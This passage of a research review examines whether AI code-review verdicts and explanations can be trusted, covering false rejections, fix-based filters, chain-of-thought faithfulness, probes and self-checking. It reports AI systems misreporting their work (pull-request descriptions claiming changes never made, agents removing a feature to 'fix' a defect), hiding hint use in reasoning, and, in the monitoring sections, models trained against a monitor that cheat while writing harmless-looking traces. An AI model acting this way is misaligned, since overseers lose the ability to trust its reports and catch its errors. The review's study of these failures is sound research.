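The full prompt asks for the second and third steps only if the answer is "no", so a model trained to carry out instructions may lean towards "no" because it can then do everything the prompt mentions. It may also have learned that people who ask for a fix usually have broken code. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities, and neither fully explains the result. The second prompt more than doubled GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval, even though it asked for an explanation of either verdict and didn't mention a fix.

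After a false rejection, the model has to describe a fault that isn't there. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of these descriptions by their main complaint:

- 48.2% claimed a logic error or a missing step, often without an input that would show it.
- 14.1% enforced a requirement that the task didn't contain.
- 13.2% claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as `<` where the code needed `<=`.
- 11.7% misread the requirement.

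Complaints about style or speed were rare. This makes the complaints harder to check, because a reader can dismiss a remark about style at a glance but has to work through the code to reject a claim that a step is missing.

Jin and Chen (2025) also tried two prompts that no longer asked for a fix and asked for the analysis before the verdict. One had the model list the requirements and check the code against each one. The other had it summarise what the code should do and what it does, then compare the two. On HumanEval, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of correct solutions with the plain prompt, 72.0% with the first alternative and 85.4% with the second. Across three models and three collections, the acceptance rate for correct solutions rose in 14 of 18 comparisons and fell in three.

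This fits the idea that reasoning helps when it comes first, but the 2025 study used only correct code, so a prompt that merely made the models more lenient would have scored just as well. An older paper, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), found that asking for a rationale, leaving it out or prompting for a chain of thought made little consistent difference to how well eight models judged Java code.

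### What the explanations contained

If an explanation contradicts its own verdict, the reader at least has a reason to doubt the verdict. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to look for such cases. They told it to ignore whether the code was correct and judge only whether the explanation supported the verdict. The number of contradictory or unclear explanations varied by model. On MBPP, with over 1,000 solutions to judge, the second prompt produced 10 from GPT-4o, 60 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 141 from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Adding the request for a fix raised GPT-4o's count to 17 and Claude's to 89 but lowered Gemini's to 97.

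GPT-4o and Gemini also usually contradicted themselves in opposite ways. GPT-4o rejected the code and then described it as correct in 93% of its 61 contradictions, while Gemini accepted the code and then described a defect in 88% of its 147.

A reviewer could distrust a verdict when its explanation openly contradicts it, but this would catch few of the errors. GPT-4o made roughly 1,090 false rejections with the two prompts that asked for explanations, and at most 57 of those (about 5%) came with an explanation that favoured the code.

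The researchers then took the buggy solutions that the models had correctly rejected with the full prompt and checked whether the explanations named the actual fault. The explanations matched the recorded symptom 91% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and collection. Symptoms are easy to match because the list is short and includes "incorrect output", which fits most bugs in a small function. The explanations matched the type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time. Similarly, correct vulnerability verdicts often come with the wrong root cause.

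The match rate for bug types probably understates how useful the explanations were. In one published example, a digit-counting function should loop until a number reaches 0 but stops at 12. The explanation pointed to that condition and gave the right value, which is all a developer would need to fix it. It still counted as a mismatch because it described the bug as missing logic, while the bug was labeled as a wrong value. The explanation also contains a mistake that wasn't caught in grading. It describes the loop as stopping early for the input 11,223,305, but if the loop removes one digit at a time, that number never becomes 12 and the program never stops.

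Explanations matched the bug most often, 81% of the time, when the bug was missing logic. When the bug was superfluous logic, 55% of explanations named the wrong type of bug. Models may tend to describe bugs as something missing.

### Running the model's own fix

Asking for a fix makes verdicts worse, but it also produces code that a computer can test. Jin and Chen use this in their Fix-guided Verification Filter, which acts only when a model answers "no" and supplies a fix. The filter runs the original code and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement.

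| Original code | Model's fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Changes the verdict to "yes", since the fix changed nothing that the tests can detect |
| Passes | Fails | Changes the verdict to "yes", since the fix broke working code |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the "no", since the fix repaired a real fault |
| Fails | Fails | Falls back on the benchmark's tests and has the model judge again, up to twice, with the failed tests in view; keeps the "no" if this settles nothing |

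Averaged over the five models, false rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptances rose, by at most 2.5 points, because some buggy programs pass the available tests. Gemini's false acceptances fell slightly on two collections. The filter can't have caused that, since it never turns a "yes" into a "no", so some of the changes probably reflect variation between runs.

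The full prompt raised GPT-4o's false rejection rate, and the filter only brought it back to roughly where it was when the model gave just a verdict. After filtering, the rate was 23.2% on HumanEval and 40.0% on MBPP, compared with 26.2% and 35.9% for verdicts alone. The other four models' rates after filtering were well below their verdict-only rates on both collections.

These gains rely on the benchmark's own tests, which a reviewer of new code won't have. A reviewer who had them could run them on the original code and would hardly need the model's opinion. Comparing the original code with the fix is more useful in practice because it doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance. If the two versions give different outputs for some input, the developer can look at that input and decide which output meets the requirement. If they give the same output on every test, the tests haven't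 shown that the problem the model reported matters.

The direction of the effect is better established than its size. The experiment used only short, self-contained functions, and its models are now old. Jin and Chen also used one wording for each prompt, and results of this kind are sensitive to such details. With the verdict-only prompt, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct HumanEval solutions in their 2025 study and 73.8% in their 2026 study. Some of the rejections counted as false may be fair, since a brief requirement can have more than one reasonable reading.

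### Newer models and real pull requests

Newer models still over-correct. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) gave coding agents five correct pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project submitted for review before merging, and told them to review each change and fix any problems it introduced. In 25 runs per model, Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code 64% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 80% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 100%. Five pull requests is a small sample, some of the edits may have been harmless, and the agents couldn't compile the code or run tests. Wynter's company also sells a checker that the study evaluates. The study is still relevant because its instruction, like the full prompt, asks for fixes before anyone has established that something needs fixing.

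Wynter also found a problem with treating a fix as evidence. In 44 of 125 runs on 25 other pull requests, which did contain planted defects, Fable 5.1 working alone removed the defect by removing the feature, usually by deleting or emptying a newly added file. A test that checked only for the defect would have counted each of these runs as a successful repair.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked current coding agents whether finished implementations in real projects were correct, and the agents were right 53% of the time. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the top five findings from Claude Opus 5 included 71.9% of known bugs in pull requests, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6. These results are compatible because a reviewer that lists five suspicions can include the real bug without being able to tell whether a given piece of code is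 right, and the 71.9% figure doesn't measure how many suspicions were wrong.

Code review tools can produce many false alarms. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared tools by the share of their comments that matched a known issue. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 found more of the issues than most set-ups did, but only 7% to 8% of its comments matched one. With Opus 4.8, 16% matched, but it found fewer issues. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) describe the same trade-off in *CR-Bench*, where review agents designed to find every hidden issue also produce many spurious findings. Similarly, GPT-4o with the full prompt rejected every buggy HumanEval solution, but also most of the correct ones.

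Between 25% and 38% of the comments from OpenCodeReview's own tool are on target, partly because a second pass deletes any comment that the diff (the record of lines a change adds and removes) directly contradicts. The pass keeps comments that depend on code outside the diff, so it removes false alarms without deleting many valid findings.

Cynthia and colleagues examined the explanations in 54,713 review comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex on 341 Python projects. They counted a comment as useful if a person marked it as resolved or reported having acted on it. Comments with a ready-made code change were useful 75.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those without one. Comments without any explanation had the highest rate, 83.7%, but there were only 653 of them, and most concerned simple matters such as documentation and naming. Only 16 of the 653 dealt with functional defects, so the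 study provides little evidence on whether explanations help with those.

Comments whose explanations cited a rule, a benefit or an example had slightly higher odds of being useful (8% to 14%), after allowing for their other features. Clearer writing hardly helped. These results don't measure correctness directly, because a developer can resolve a wrong comment or ignore a correct one.

In a sample of 470 unresolved comments that developers had replied to, the developers called 63 factually wrong or false alarms. In 64 other cases the code fit project constraints that the agent couldn't see, and in 12 the agent had missed an existing fix. One developer replied that the check was four lines above. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also complained of feedback that was wrong because it ignored relevant code outside the pull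 request, and asking a model for a longer explanation would not give it that code.

### Descriptions of changes

Agents also write the descriptions of their own pull requests, and reviewers often read these first. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 descriptions and found that 1.7% clearly failed to match the code. The mismatch rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. In a hand-sorted set of 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions, the most common fault, at 45.4%, was claiming changes the agent had never made.

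The score is rough. It compares the length of the description with the size of the change, checks whether the file types it mentions were edited, and compares its language with the type of task. In a hand-checked sample, it found only 55% of the clear mismatches, and 26% of its alarms were false. Many of the mismatches are probably easy to spot. The researchers advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and stock phrases about starting work, which suggests some of these pull requests were unfinished. Maintainers merged only 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the rest.

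*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions were generally close in meaning to their edits. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents were better than people at describing single commits, the individual steps of a change, but worse at summarising whole pull requests.

A description can match its diff and still be wrong about whether the change works. If an agent writes that it has fixed a crash, and it has edited the right function and added a test, the description will score high on similarity to the diff even if the program still crashes. In Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, ten agents each worked through chains of 20 requests, building on their own earlier code and deciding when to submit each piece of work as finished. Depending on the agent, 16% to 34% of the submissions failed hidden tests.

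## Does it matter whether the stated reasoning is the reasoning the model used?

Suppose a C function copies a user's name into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length. The function's name is `unsafe_copy_name`, a comment above it reads "reviewed by security", and a nearby line checks the length of the user's email address. A model reviews the function and explains its verdict. The explanation's soundness depends on the code, but it is faithful only if it describes how the model actually reached that verdict.

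| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The model followed the name to the copy, found no length check, called the function vulnerable and gave that as its reason. | The model mistook the email check for a check on the name, called the function safe and cited that check. |
| Unfaithful | The model called the function vulnerable because its name contains "unsafe", then wrote that the copy has no length check. | The model called the function safe because of the comment, then cited the email check. |

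An explanation that states the reasoning the model used could match word for word one that doesn't, whether the reasoning is sound or unsound. A reviewer who reads the code can tell whether the reasoning is sound, but can't tell from the code or the explanation whether the model used it.

A reviewer can certify this one verdict without knowing whether the stated reasoning is the reasoning the model used. The length check is missing regardless of whether the model looked for it or guessed from the function's name, just as 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051 however someone found them. Faithful reasoning is also not enough to certify a verdict, because a model can misread the code and report its reasoning accurately.

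*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which a reasoning trace is faithful only if it follows correct procedure and also reflects how the model decided. By that definition, the explanation described in the table as faithful but unsound would not be faithful. The stricter definition doesn't save the reviewer any work, though, because someone still has to check the procedure against the code.

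Barez and colleagues also discuss the view that faithfulness is unnecessary. A model might reach a correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then explain it with textbook medicine. A doctor could still use the explanation to verify the diagnosis. They object that such explanations can lead people to trust the model too much and can hide systematic errors. That is a good objection to trusting the model on other patients, but it doesn't affect a diagnosis the doctor has verified.

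### Predicting the next verdict

If the word "unsafe" produced the verdict on `unsafe_copy_name`, the model may miss the same flaw in a function called `copy_address` and wrongly flag a harmless function with "unsafe" in its name. A faithful explanation would let the reviewer anticipate both errors. Scores fell in Lu and colleagues' rewriting test, which suggests that this kind of reliance on appearances matters in practice.

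Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much explanations help with such predictions. They turned seven datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. A second model, the predictor, saw a question, the first model's answer, and a similar question that differed in at most two features. It then predicted the first model's answer to the similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

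(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raises the predictor's accuracy from 75% to 82% achieves 7 of the 25 possible percentage points, or 28%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, this share ranged from 11% to 37%, and the predictors' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider can't work out from the question and answer.

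However, depending on the model, 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between doing nothing, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to do nothing, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the genders.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts and found that explanations from two Qwen models (8 billion and 397 billion parameters) didn't help any of five predictors. The researchers suggest that the different tasks may explain why their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues. Code review is also open-ended, and much more complex than a question with a dozen labelled features, so the gains on tabular questions may not carry over to it.

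### Hints that the model uses but doesn't mention

To test faithfulness, researchers most often add a hint to the prompt, check whether it changes the answer, and then check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position on new questions even when it was wrong, and their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

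Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran a similar test on models that write long reasoning traces. The researchers included a hint suggesting an answer in the prompt and looked at cases where the model adopted that answer. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4" and wrote out several steps, making up some arithmetic to arrive at 4.

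These rates depend a lot on the test. Barez and colleagues cite another study in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't have the same training in reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the same pattern holds in code review, a model that finds a bug because a comment gives it away may present the finding as its own analysis. The finding would still be correct, but a team that took it as a sign of the model's skill would overestimate how well the model finds bugs in code without such comments.

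Researchers can also put a hint into the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests this by inserting a sentence into a model's trace that tells it to leave something, such as Einstein, out of its answer and gives a reason, which can be mild or openly hateful. The researchers then check whether the model discloses the sentence's influence, and according to the title, models don't.

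Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short text has to leave out most of what happened in the model, so it can omit the hint and still report other real influences. In some of the models they tested, over half of the traces that failed a hint test were faithful by other measures. This is a fair point about the word "unfaithful", but it does little to help a reviewer who wants to know whether a comment swayed the verdict, because the omitted influence is the one the reviewer needs to know about.

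Models also write unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found such reasoning on standard benchmarks, including cases where a model gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions and justified it differently each time. A reviewer can check for this by asking in separate sessions whether a function is safe and whether it is vulnerable. If the model answers "yes" both times, at least one of its explanations is unsound.

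### Editing the reasoning or the question

Another way to test a reasoning trace is to change it and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting traces short, adding mistakes and paraphrasing. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models could often still reach the correct answer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model still answered 12 for the square root of 144 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" was deleted from its trace.

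If editing a step in the trace leaves the answer unchanged, the model could reach that answer without the original step. The step may still have influenced the original answer, because a model may have several routes to an answer, and Barez and colleagues note that one can take over when another is blocked. A changed answer can also mislead, because the edited trace may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the answer may have changed only because the text was unfamiliar. Even if every written step affects the answer, the trace may leave out other influences.

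In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked a model to answer a question, then rewrite the question so that its answer would change to a given target. They gave the rewritten question back to the model as a new one and checked whether it produced the target. They tested seven models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on six datasets.

Most models could write a revised question, and it usually had the intended effect, but the results varied widely. On school-level mathematics problems, most models succeeded less than 10% of the time. One problem asked for the final weight of a box of sweets, which was 16 pounds. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters had to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. It changed one of the weights from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22, and then answered 26 when given the revised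 problem.

In this example, the model wrote a question whose correct answer was not the target answer, and then answered its own question incorrectly. The low success rate on mathematics may therefore reflect poor arithmetic more than poor self-knowledge. Success rates on these problems rose significantly when the original answer and the instruction to revise the problem were still in the conversation. A fresh session is therefore important, because otherwise the model may just repeat the target answer.

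The same method would work in code review without access to the model's internals. A reviewer could ask the model which small edit would change its verdict from "vulnerable" to "safe", make that edit, and submit the code in a new session. If the model says that adding a length check would make the function safe but still calls it vulnerable after the check is added, its explanation left something out. The reviewer should also rename the function, since a different verdict would reveal an influence that the model is unlikely to mention.

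### When the model needs to write the reasoning out

Barez and colleagues conclude that a reasoning trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation of a model. They argue, in part, that a model computes many things in parallel, while a trace is a single line of text that can follow only some of them. For instance, researchers who looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 partly with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near those two. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one.

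Barez and colleagues still consider reasoning traces useful for communication and debugging, but they object to people treating the traces as explanations without further checks. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model.

In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues argue that most demonstrations of unfaithful reasoning use questions that the model can answer without reasoning, such as adding 36 and 59. The trace may then be a rationalisation. But if the model can't get the answer without writing out the steps, the steps must contain some of the reasoning behind it, and a reader can learn from them. In the paper's experiments on tasks that required reasoning, monitors that read the trace detected what they were meant to detect almost every time.

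In a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, monitors that read models' reasoning traces were highly reliable at catching cheating on coding tasks. But when the researchers used a monitor's judgement as part of the training signal, the models learned to write harmless-looking traces while continuing to cheat.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) identifies a gap in Emmons and colleagues' argument, which is that a reasoning trace may be necessary for the answer without showing everything that influenced it. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B a medical task with 10 possible thyroid conditions and up to 22 facts about each patient. They counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it.

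Researchers measured a fact's influence by comparing how often the model was right with and without the fact in the prompt, using at least a thousand sampled traces for each final estimate. If a model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact must have influenced at least 10 of every 50 correct answers, or 20%. The true share may be higher, because the fact may also have influenced answers that the model would have got right without it.

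On average, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a "query on thyroxine" entry in the patient's record influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never presented either one as a factor. Just mentioning a detail didn't count, because models often copy out all the patient's details before they start. A model judge labeled the reasoning, and it agreed with the researchers on 93% to 95% of the labels they checked.

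The two facts might have affected the answer only after the reasoning was done. To test this for each fact, Bürger and colleagues took traces written without it and cut them off where the model had settled on an answer. They then added the fact to the prompt, kept the model's internal state for the trace as it was, and measured how much the answer changed. The change was about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence had come through the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention either fact.

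Emmons and colleagues' results can still hold for some tasks. Bürger and colleagues suggest that reasoning will reveal an influence if the model has to devote enough consecutive steps to it, but not necessarily if the influence slightly biases many steps about other things. In code review, a model that follows an attacker's input through five functions probably has to write down where the input goes. But a reassuring comment could bias how the model reads all five functions without the model ever mentioning it. The code review example is only an analogy, since the experiments used no code and no model above 31 billion parameters.

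Reasoning traces from the strongest models may also be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor through its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra conceals its reasons in ordinary code reviews. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models besides reading the trace.

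### Looking inside the model

One candidate is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's hidden states whether an answer is correct. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), a probe on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model had an ROC-AUC above 0.9 on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. This means that, given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, the probe would rate the correct one higher more than 90% of the time.

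Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, applied the idea to code. They showed a model pairs of correct and incorrect programs for the same task, recorded its hidden states (the numbers it computes internally), and looked for a direction that separated the two. A new program scores higher the further the model's hidden states for it lie in the "correct" direction.

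One task was to add up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. An incorrect program added up those in the odd positions instead. CodeLlama 7B assigned that program a higher probability than the correct one, and asking the model how confident it was in each program didn't rank the correct one higher either. The score from the model's hidden states did rank the correct program higher.

Across four models, this score outperformed both the models' stated confidence and the probabilities they assigned to the code. On HumanEval, using the score to choose among several attempts solved 21.3% more tasks than taking a single attempt, while the best existing method solved 17.7% more. On BigCodeBench, which has harder tasks that use external libraries, the gain was 51.1%. But choosing at random gained 32.5% there, which means that much of the improvement didn't come from the hidden states.

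Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, then tested how dependable the signal was. The original method had picked the correct program out of four 41% to 63% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 25% for guessing. They varied the prompt, where they read the hidden states and how they calculated the direction. On BigCodeBench, the same combination was best for all four models and reached 71% to 77%, but on HumanEval the best combination differed from model to model.

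The score also depended on where the training examples came from. When the researchers kept the best BigCodeBench combination but took the examples from another collection, MBPP+, accuracy on BigCodeBench fell to between 36% and 41% for three of the four models. With examples that a language model had made up, accuracy was 16% to 28%, which is about as good as guessing or worse. Some combinations transferred much better to HumanEval, and one reached 79% there for Qwen with examples from MBPP+. A team would need labelled examples from its own code to find out how well a combination transfers to that code.

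Correct and incorrect programs often differ in style and variable names, so a probe may learn those differences instead of correctness. To prevent this, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues made incorrect programs by introducing one small fault into a correct one, such as replacing `and` with `or`. On BigCodeBench, a direction learned from these pairs separated other pairs of the same kind very well. It didn't carry over to the more realistic task of choosing among programs that models had written.

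A probe may also be measuring how hard the task is. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that hidden states can predict whether a model's code will be correct before there is any code to judge. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, early in a model's reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions across different questions once the researchers accounted for difficulty. They could still help distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, so difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

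Difficulty is still useful for deciding which reviews to check first. On factual questions, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that a probe gave much more realistic estimates of a reasoning model's chance of being right than the model did. In one example, the model stated a confidence of 90 for a wrong answer. The probe was less useful for picking the correct answer from several candidates.

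In these comparisons, hidden states predict whether an answer is correct better than the model's statements about its own confidence do. The studies don't compare a probe with a reviewer who checks a written justification against the code. A probe's score isn't a certificate, because it doesn't identify which line to look at and a reviewer can't confirm it independently. The score also comes from the same model as the verdict, so if the model has mistaken an email check for a check on the name, its hidden states may well reflect the same mistake. Teams that use a closed model usually can't read its hidden states.

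## Can a model check its own justification, or another model's?

A reviewer who has no time to check a justification against the code could ask a model to do it. The model that wrote the answer can reread it in the same conversation, or judge it in a new one, where it sees the question and the answer but not the discussion that led to them. A different model can also judge the answer.

Having a model reread its own justification is probably the weakest check, because whatever misled the model is still in the conversation. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) describes the evidence on this kind of self-correction as mixed. A fresh copy of the model doesn't see the earlier text, but it has the same training and may misread the same line in the same way. A different model is less likely to do that, though the paper also cites studies in which leading models often made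 highly correlated mistakes.

Six recent studies are relevant to how well a model can check a justification, but they used mathematics, medical images and general questions, not code review, so their figures are a poor guide to error rates on code. Lu and colleagues also gave their model judge a reference explanation to compare with, which a reviewer with a new report does not have.

### Shared errors

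Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives 1,000 answers and 200 of them (20%) are wrong. A checker accepts 95% of the 800 right answers, or 760. If it also accepts 20% of the wrong ones, or 40, then 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it instead accepts 60% of the wrong ones, or 120, then about 14% of the accepted answers are wrong.

| Wrong answers that the checker accepts (invented figures) | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
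|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 760 | 40 | 5% |
| 60% | 760 | 120 | 14% |
| 95% | 760 | 190 | 20% |

The checker in the last row accepts wrong answers as often as right ones, so its approval is no evidence that an answer is correct. Its overall accuracy is still 77% because most of the answers it checks are right. A team choosing a checker therefore needs to know how often it accepts wrong answers, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

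Shared errors raise that rate. If a model mistakes the check on the email address for a check on the name, as in the earlier example, a checker that makes the same error will accept the answer and will probably find the justification clear and accurate.

More checkers help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and two checkers each accept 20% of the wrong answers and 95% of the right ones. If their errors are independent, both will accept 8 wrong answers and 722 right ones, so about 1% of the answers that pass both checks are wrong. If the second checker accepts exactly the same answers as the first, 5% of the answers that pass are wrong, the same as with one checker.

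### Models judging their own wrong answers

A high acceptance rate for wrong answers doesn't prove that the checker shares the author's errors, because the checker may just be lenient with everyone. To tell the difference, researchers can give the same wrong answers to several models, including the one that wrote them. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, did this with six small models, of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, that can read images as well as text. (They are a different team from Jin and Chen.)

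Each model answered questions about medical images from five collections. A fresh copy of the model was then given the image, the question and the answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the copies accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. The published averages imply that they accepted about 84% of the right ones, so a right answer was only about 1.2 times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one. If 20% of all answers were wrong, about 17% of the accepted answers would be wrong too.

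The researchers then collected 20,394 wrong answers and had all six models judge every one, without identifying its author. After adjusting for differences in how lenient the models were and how believable their mistakes were, the researchers found that every model was still more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models. The odds ratio for accepting its own errors versus other models' errors ranged from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B. If a model accepts half of the other models' wrong answers, a ratio of 2.32 means it accepts about 70% of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 means it accepts about 90%.

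A model might favour its own answers because of their style, whether or not they are right. To test this, Jin and colleagues used 1,200 answers, half of them right. Models favoured their own answers in both halves, but on average the preference was 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers. The difference ranged from 26 points stronger for Gemma-4 to 7 points weaker for Phi-4, so the experiment is weak evidence about any single model. Removing a model's name from its answer doesn't stop the model from favouring it.

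The 71.0% may be unusually high. In a smaller comparison by the same team, models accepted wrong answers about medical images 22 to 34 percentage points more often than wrong answers about everyday images. Larger models might also do better. Models' preference for their own errors is more worrying for code review, because coding agents often review their own changes.

Such a preference can do more damage when a model uses its own verdicts as feedback. Jin and colleagues had the models answer, check and revise over five rounds, and average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the collection, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong after the last round but approved by the checker, and the models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9%.

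### A narrower question for the checker

One remedy is to have a fresh copy of the model solve the problem without seeing the first answer, then compare the two answers. Jin and colleagues tried this on 1,503 wrong answers. The copy was right in 8% of cases, made the same or a compatible error in 76%, and made some other error or gave an unclear answer in the rest. When they used agreement between the two answers as the test, they accepted about 90% of the wrong answers, which is worse than asking the model to check.

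MirageCheck, the paper's own method, uses the second answer to decide what to look at. Suppose the original answer places a shadow in the left lung and the second answer places it in the right. The model turns this disagreement into a neutral question about which side the shadow is on. A fresh copy of the model receives only the image and that question, and records what it observes. The model then matches the observation to one of the two answers, with neither labeled as the original. The method keeps the original answer only if the observation supports it.

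MirageCheck reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from just over 70% to 39.5%, but the published averages imply that it also reduced the share of right answers accepted, from about 84% to 62%. Acceptance became better evidence that an answer was right, but the evidence was still weak, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. In the five-round experiment, accuracy with MirageCheck stayed at about 41%, so it prevented the decline but did not meaningfully improve accuracy.

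The idea may work better on code, where a narrow question often has an answer that anyone can confirm. If two models disagree about whether a function limits the length of a name, a reviewer can read one line to see which variable the length check measures, without trusting either model.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

A right answer with a wrong explanation tests whether a model can judge a justification separately from the answer. Mancoridis and Hitzig asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to create such cases by answering a question correctly and presenting a wrong explanation as if it were right. Their prompt included an example in which 2 + 2 is 4 because adding two and two "gives five due to carrying the extra unit". Each model then received the question and its own text in a separate prompt and had to say whether the answer was right but the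 reasoning incorrect or misleading.

The models said "yes" in about 79% of cases, for an average score of 0.58 on a scale where 0 matches guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o scored 1.00, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.33 and GPT-5 scored −0.05.

These scores are hard to interpret. GPT-5 may have failed to detect its wrong explanations, or it may not have written any, and no outside judge checked which. The expected reply was always "yes", so a model that tends to answer "yes" would also score well. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they need to separate this tendency from real consistency. Also, a model that plants an error on purpose can presumably produce the correct reasoning. It may do worse with an error it made by accident, since it has already treated that reasoning as correct.

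In a similar test, the models had to write an incomplete explanation for a right answer and then recognise that it was incomplete. The average score was −0.08, no better than guessing. Failing to recognise incomplete explanations would be a problem in code review, where a justification for "safe" often leaves out a path through the program. However, the low score may be partly due to the test's design. In the prompt's example, the question is which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the explanation is that 11 is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. That isn't a general proof that 11 is prime, but it rules out the other three options, so a model could reasonably call it complete.

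Mancoridis and Hitzig averaged 12 tests of this kind into a measure of self-consistency and compared it with how often the models repeated clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. More consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on medical exam questions. By the fitted estimate, a model that scored 0.3 higher on this measure had about 40% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

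The pattern held only between models. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept. The comparison covered only ten models and had no experimental control, so the link could have many causes, including a general tendency to say "yes". The result is still a useful warning to a team choosing a review model, because a model that reliably approves its own work may be repeating its mistakes.

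### Changing only the explanation

Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, measured how much an explanation affects a checker by changing only the explanation. They used 400 questions that require combining facts from several passages. One call to a DeepSeek model produced an answer and an explanation, which they call a rationale. A second call received the passages, the answer and one of several versions of the explanation, and returned its own final answer and a judgment of whether the passages supported the proposed one.

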